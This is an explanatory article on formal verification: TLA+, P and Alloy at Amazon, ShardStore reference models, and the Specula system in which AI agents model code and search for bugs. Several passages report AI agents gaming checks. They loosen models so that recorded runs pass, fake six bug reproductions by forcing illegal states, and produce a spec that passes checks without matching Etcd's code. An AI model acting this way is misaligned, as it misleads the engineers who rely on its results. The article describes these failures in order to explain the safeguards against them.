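Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) describe Alloy as relational first-order logic with transitive closure. An Alloy model consists of sets, relations between their members, and rules. For instance, a relation could record which process is waiting for which. Transitive closure follows such links through any number of steps, so a single line can require that no process waits, directly or indirectly, for itself. The Alloy Analyzer searches for a counterexample among all arrangements up to a size the user chooses.

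### Design errors found at Amazon

Engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS) have used TLA+ since 2011. Newcombe, Rath and colleagues (2015), in *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods*, report that they had applied it to ten large systems, and that engineers could learn it and get useful results in two to three weeks. An earlier version, *Use of Formal Methods at Amazon Web Services* (2014), lists results for some of the more complex systems:

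| System and component | Lines of specification | Result |
|---|---|---|
| S3 (file storage), network algorithm | 804 | 2 bugs, and more in proposed optimisations |
| S3, redistribution of data | 645 | 1 bug, and another in the first proposed fix |
| DynamoDB (database), replication and group membership | 939 | 3 bugs |
| EBS (virtual disks), volume management | 102 | 3 bugs |
| Lock manager, lock-free data structure | 223 | More confidence, but a missed liveness bug because nobody checked liveness |
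| Lock manager, replication and reconfiguration | 318 | 1 bug, and a verified optimisation |

Rath, who designed DynamoDB's replication, had tested it with simulated network failures and written informal proofs, which exposed several bugs in early versions. He then learned TLA+ and wrote the specification in a couple of weeks. TLC found that a sequence of failures and recovery steps could lose data. The shortest sequence had 35 steps, and design reviews, code reviews and tests had all missed it. Another engineer modelled an algorithm with a known bug that had surfaced only after months of testing. TLC found the bug in seconds, then showed that the fix the team had already reviewed didn't work.

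Writing the specifications also helped. One specification exposed no bugs but revealed several important ambiguities in the documentation. Newcombe modelled a colleague's replication design and understood it well enough to propose a change that made write operations much faster. Rath's informal proofs support Jackson and Wing's point that careful thinking can find errors without a formal language. But Newcombe and colleagues don't count the errors people noticed while writing. They credit the model checker with at least five of the ten bugs in the table, two in the S3 network algorithm and three in DynamoDB.

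A model can also leave out the part that matters. Lamport's *Industrial Use of TLA+* includes an account from Intel, where engineers checked parts of a processor before anyone wrote the circuit code. Only one microarchitecture bug in those parts showed up in the finished chip. According to the account, the engineers missed it because they had accepted an unfounded claim that the affected logic would never interact with certain protocols.

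By 2023, a search of Amazon's code repositories had found more than 100 TLA+ models (Amazon Web Services, 2023). But *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS* (Brooker and Desai, 2025) explains that many engineers struggled with TLA+ because it looks more like mathematics than programming. Many teams now use P, a language that describes a system as state machines that send each other messages. The S3 team used P to redesign the service so that a read always returns the latest write, and found several design bugs early.

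Engineers who modelled the commit protocol of the Aurora database in P and TLA+ found a way to reduce the network round trips for a distributed commit from 2 to 1.5. Brooker and Desai say such improvements happen because writing a protocol down formally leads to a better understanding of it, and because being able to check a proposed change makes cautious engineers bolder. The Aurora example doesn't show how much each of these contributed.

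Some failures are hard to express as safety or liveness properties. If a server slows down for a moment, its clients may time out and retry, which adds load and slows the server further. No single step violates the design, but the service becomes unusable. Brooker and Desai report that AWS increasingly studies such behaviour by simulation, partly with existing TLA+ and P models.

### A hash table as the model for a storage node

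For ShardStore, a program that stores S3's data on disk, the team wrote reference models in Rust, an ordinary programming language. *Using Lightweight Formal Methods to Validate a Key-Value Storage Node* (Bornholt, Joshi and colleagues, 2021) reports 450 lines of models for 44,048 lines of implementation. ShardStore keeps its index in a complicated structure on disk, while the model of the index is a simple hash table.

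A testing tool generates random sequences of operations, runs each on both the model and the real code, and compares the results. The team runs tens of millions of sequences before every deployment. The model also defines which recent changes the system may lose in a crash. Other tools test concurrent operations by trying different orders in which the threads could run.

The checks kept 16 issues from reaching production. One involved the way ShardStore marks blocks of data on disk. Each block starts with two fixed bytes and a random identifier, and the identifier appears again at the end. It could go wrong like this:

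1. The end of a block's second identifier spills onto a new disk page, and a crash loses that page.
2. After the restart, ShardStore writes another block at the start of the lost page. This block begins with the two fixed bytes.
3. By chance, those bytes match the lost end of the identifier, so the damaged block looks intact.
4. The cleanup program skips to where the damaged block seems to end, which is inside the new block. It therefore misses the new block and discards it.

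Tools detected all 16 issues that Bornholt and colleagues reported, two of which were mistakes in the reference models themselves. The count includes only problems that reached the team's automated checks before release. Developers said they had found more while working on their own machines, but nobody recorded how many of those they found by writing the models.

The checks also missed a bug in the code that handles data missing from the cache. All the tests used a very large cache, so they rarely ran that code. A reviewer found the bug, and the tests found it too after the team made the cache smaller.

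### Specula derives the model from the code

In these projects, engineers decided what to model. Cheng, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Specula*, describe a system in which AI agents do this too. It starts from existing code and works in six stages:

1. **Find the properties.** The agents read the code, comments, tests, bug reports and documentation, and propose invariants. They have to cite evidence for each one.
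2. **Write a model.** The agents translate the relevant code into TLA+ actions and leave out details that no invariant depends on. For a hash map, for example, they model the entries but not the hash function.
3. **Make smaller models.** Each one concentrates on a risky situation, such as a change in which servers may vote, and simplifies or disables other actions.
4. **Compare the model with the code.** The agents add logging to the program, run it, and use TLC to check whether the model allows the recorded behaviour.
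5. **Search for violations.** TLC explores the smaller models. If it can't search deeply enough in the time available, it also tries long random sequences.
6. **Reproduce the bug.** The agents write a test that makes the real program follow the steps TLC found.

In the fourth stage, an agent can get a model to pass by making it too permissive. For example, a lock model in which any process may enter at any time would allow every recorded run. Specula therefore also checks repaired models against the invariants, which this lock model would violate.

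Cheng and colleagues found that an agent had incorrectly repaired a model of Kudu, a database. Kudu uses the Raft protocol to keep copies of a log identical on several servers. To make the model match a recorded run, the agent let each new message overwrite the end of a server's log. A delayed message could then delete an entry that the servers had already committed, which violated an invariant. The correct repair overwrites entries only when they conflict.

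Specula found 249 bugs in 48 open-source systems, including MongoDB and several implementations of Raft. Of these, 207 were new and the others were known but not yet fixed. Cheng and colleagues reported 89 bugs to developers, who have confirmed 68 and fixed 24.

One bug was in libgomp, the library that programs compiled with GCC use for parallel computation. Threads in these programs can wait for one another at a barrier. One part of the code woke a waiting thread without marking that there was work to do, so the thread could go back to sleep and hang the program. The bug had been there for at least five years. The run that found it also found a bug in an unreleased patch, and took about six hours of computing and an hour and a half of human review.

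TLC found 200 of the 249 bugs, or about 80%. The agents found the other 49 while reading the code and writing the models. These counts are the clearest available split between errors found by writing and errors found by running TLC, although some of the 49 might have come from reading the code alone.

Specula's procedure seems to matter as much as the agent's ability to write TLA+. On five of the systems, Specula found 62 bugs with Claude Opus 4.8. Claude Code found two with the same model and no special tools, and three when it had the official TLA+ tools. With weaker models, Specula found ten bugs using Claude Sonnet 4.6 and none using Haiku 4.5. Sonnet also faked six bug reproductions by putting the program into an illegal state.

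The agents had to repair all 48 models and revise invariants for 36 systems. Of the violations that reached the last stage, 47.5% were real bugs, while in 48.8% the evidence pointed to a mistake in the model or the invariant. Without reproduction, about half the reports would have been false alarms.

Donaldson points out that bug counts in fuzzing depend as much on how reliable the tested software already was as on how good the method is, so the number of bugs Specula found doesn't measure how thorough it is. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the agents may omit behaviour or properties. Trace comparison covers only recorded runs, so the faulty lock with a one-step model could pass if the unlucky timing never occurred in them.

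### Sixteen fixes from a few prompts

The 16 sets of fixes to Anthropic's software came from a much simpler procedure. According to Tolmach and Klaus, the model Opus 5.5 formalised the Claude Agent SDK, a package for building agents, in Lean and sometimes TLA+. Some of the fixes were for race conditions, timing-dependent errors like the one in the lock. Tolmach and Klaus think this works because formalisation makes the AI and any person involved reason explicitly about behaviour and assumptions.

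Tolmach and Klaus, whose company Runtime Verification sells verification services, don't trust a model of the code that nobody has checked. When an AI writes a Lean model of a TypeScript program, it may leave out an error path or assume that a callback can't call the same function again, and proofs about the model won't reveal the mistake.

They mention a test in which Claude was supposed to model Etcd, a database that uses Raft. It produced essentially the specification from the original Raft paper, which passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. In *Can LLMs model real-world systems in TLA+?*, a May 2026 post for SIGOPS, the Specula team describes an AI's model of ZooKeeper, which also coordinates servers. ZooKeeper's code updates a server's clock and then processes a message, but the AI combined the two steps. Its model therefore left out states that the program enters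 in every election, just as the one-step lock model leaves out the state in which both processes are ready.

In that earlier benchmark, leading models' specifications scored nearly 100% on syntax but only around 46% on matching the code. In the Specula experiments, Opus 4.8 scored 70% without help and 100% with Specula's procedure. Part of the improvement may come from differences in the systems chosen, but careful checking clearly reduces mismatches between specification and code.

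Formalisation can even hide the error it is supposed to expose. Tolmach and Klaus quote a mathematical example in which somebody wrongly concludes from 3^x = 5 that 3^(x+2) is 51, when it is 9 × 5 = 45. An AI translated this into Lean with *x* as a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, so any conclusion follows from it, including the wrong one. Somebody writing the statement by hand would have had to choose the type of *x*, and might have noticed the problem.

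### Keeping the model and the code in step

Engineers at Amazon often asked how they could know that the code implemented the verified design. Newcombe and colleagues answered in 2015 that "we do not know". They still considered the models worthwhile, because code that correctly implements a faulty design is still faulty. But a model that once matched the code can stop matching it after any change.

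The ShardStore team wrote early reference models in Alloy and other modelling languages, then switched to Rust so that ordinary engineers could maintain them. Unit tests use the models as simple substitutes for real components, so engineers often have to update a model to get their tests working.

Three formal-methods experts spent a total of 21 months on the first models and tests. Engineers without that background later took over most of the work, and were the last to edit 18% of the lines in the test code. The code that compares the models with ShardStore came to 8,422 lines, nearly 19 times the length of the models themselves, so most of the code to maintain is in the connection between model and program.

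AWS has since built PObserve, which checks a running system's logs against its P specification. It has the same limit as Specula's trace comparison, but it also works in production, where unusual situations eventually occur.

Agents could make it practical to rewrite a system's model after every major change. Members of the Specula team had spent months writing models of ZooKeeper and Asterinas, an operating-system kernel. A Specula run cost a median of $57 and took 3.7 hours, so checking a typical system once a month would cost about $700 a year, not counting the time people spend on the bug reports.

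A new model derived from the code may also copy its mistakes. The agents cited code and comments as evidence for 87% of their invariants, and documentation and other literature for only 20%. Standard Raft requires a committed entry to be in permanent storage on most servers, but MongoDB has a setting that requires it only to be in their memory. Specula found this in the revision history and adopted a weaker invariant. The developers had chosen the weaker guarantee deliberately to make writes faster, but if somebody had weakened it by accident, the agents might have accepted that too.

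Keeping a full proof up to date can be harder, because even a change that doesn't affect the design may break the proof. Donaldson cites reports from AWS that small, seemingly unrelated edits stopped code from verifying in Dafny and delayed releases of AWS's authorisation software. A model of the design doesn't need updating after such an edit, but it provides no guarantee about the edited code.

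### Who should write the model

Hillel Wayne, a TLA+ expert, has written in favour of AI assistance, describing in his newsletter, *Computer Things*, how Claude fixed syntax errors that beginners find very difficult. But in *LLMs are bad at vibing specifications* (2026), he notes that 4% of TLA+ specifications on GitHub now contain the word "Claude", and judges the results poor when beginners rely on it. He objects that AI can fail to do the thinking for them. Congdon, responding to Kleppmann's prediction, similarly argues that reviewing an AI's specification is useless for people who don't know enough to find holes in it.

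These objections matter less if the aim is to find bugs. A developer who doesn't know any TLA+ can still run the test that Specula produces and see the program hang. And without Specula, nobody was likely to spend months modelling most of these 48 systems by hand, so there was little human understanding to lose.

The loss is greater for a new design. Amazon's engineers often modelled a system before changing it, so what they learned could influence what they built. Specula starts with finished code, when design mistakes are harder to correct. An agent could also model a design document, but the engineer might then miss an opportunity like the faster commit in Aurora. The evidence for this loss is anecdotal, since the Amazon reports don't compare engineers who wrote a model with engineers who only received one.

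An engineer who delegates the writing of a specification can still make some of the decisions. Tolmach and Klaus list questions that somebody has to answer before proving anything about a queue that several threads share: whether items must leave in the order they arrived, whether memory allocation can fail, and which operations happen in a single step. An agent could ask the engineer these questions before it writes any TLA+. For the lock, asking whether another process can act between the check and the entry might expose the bug before TLC runs.
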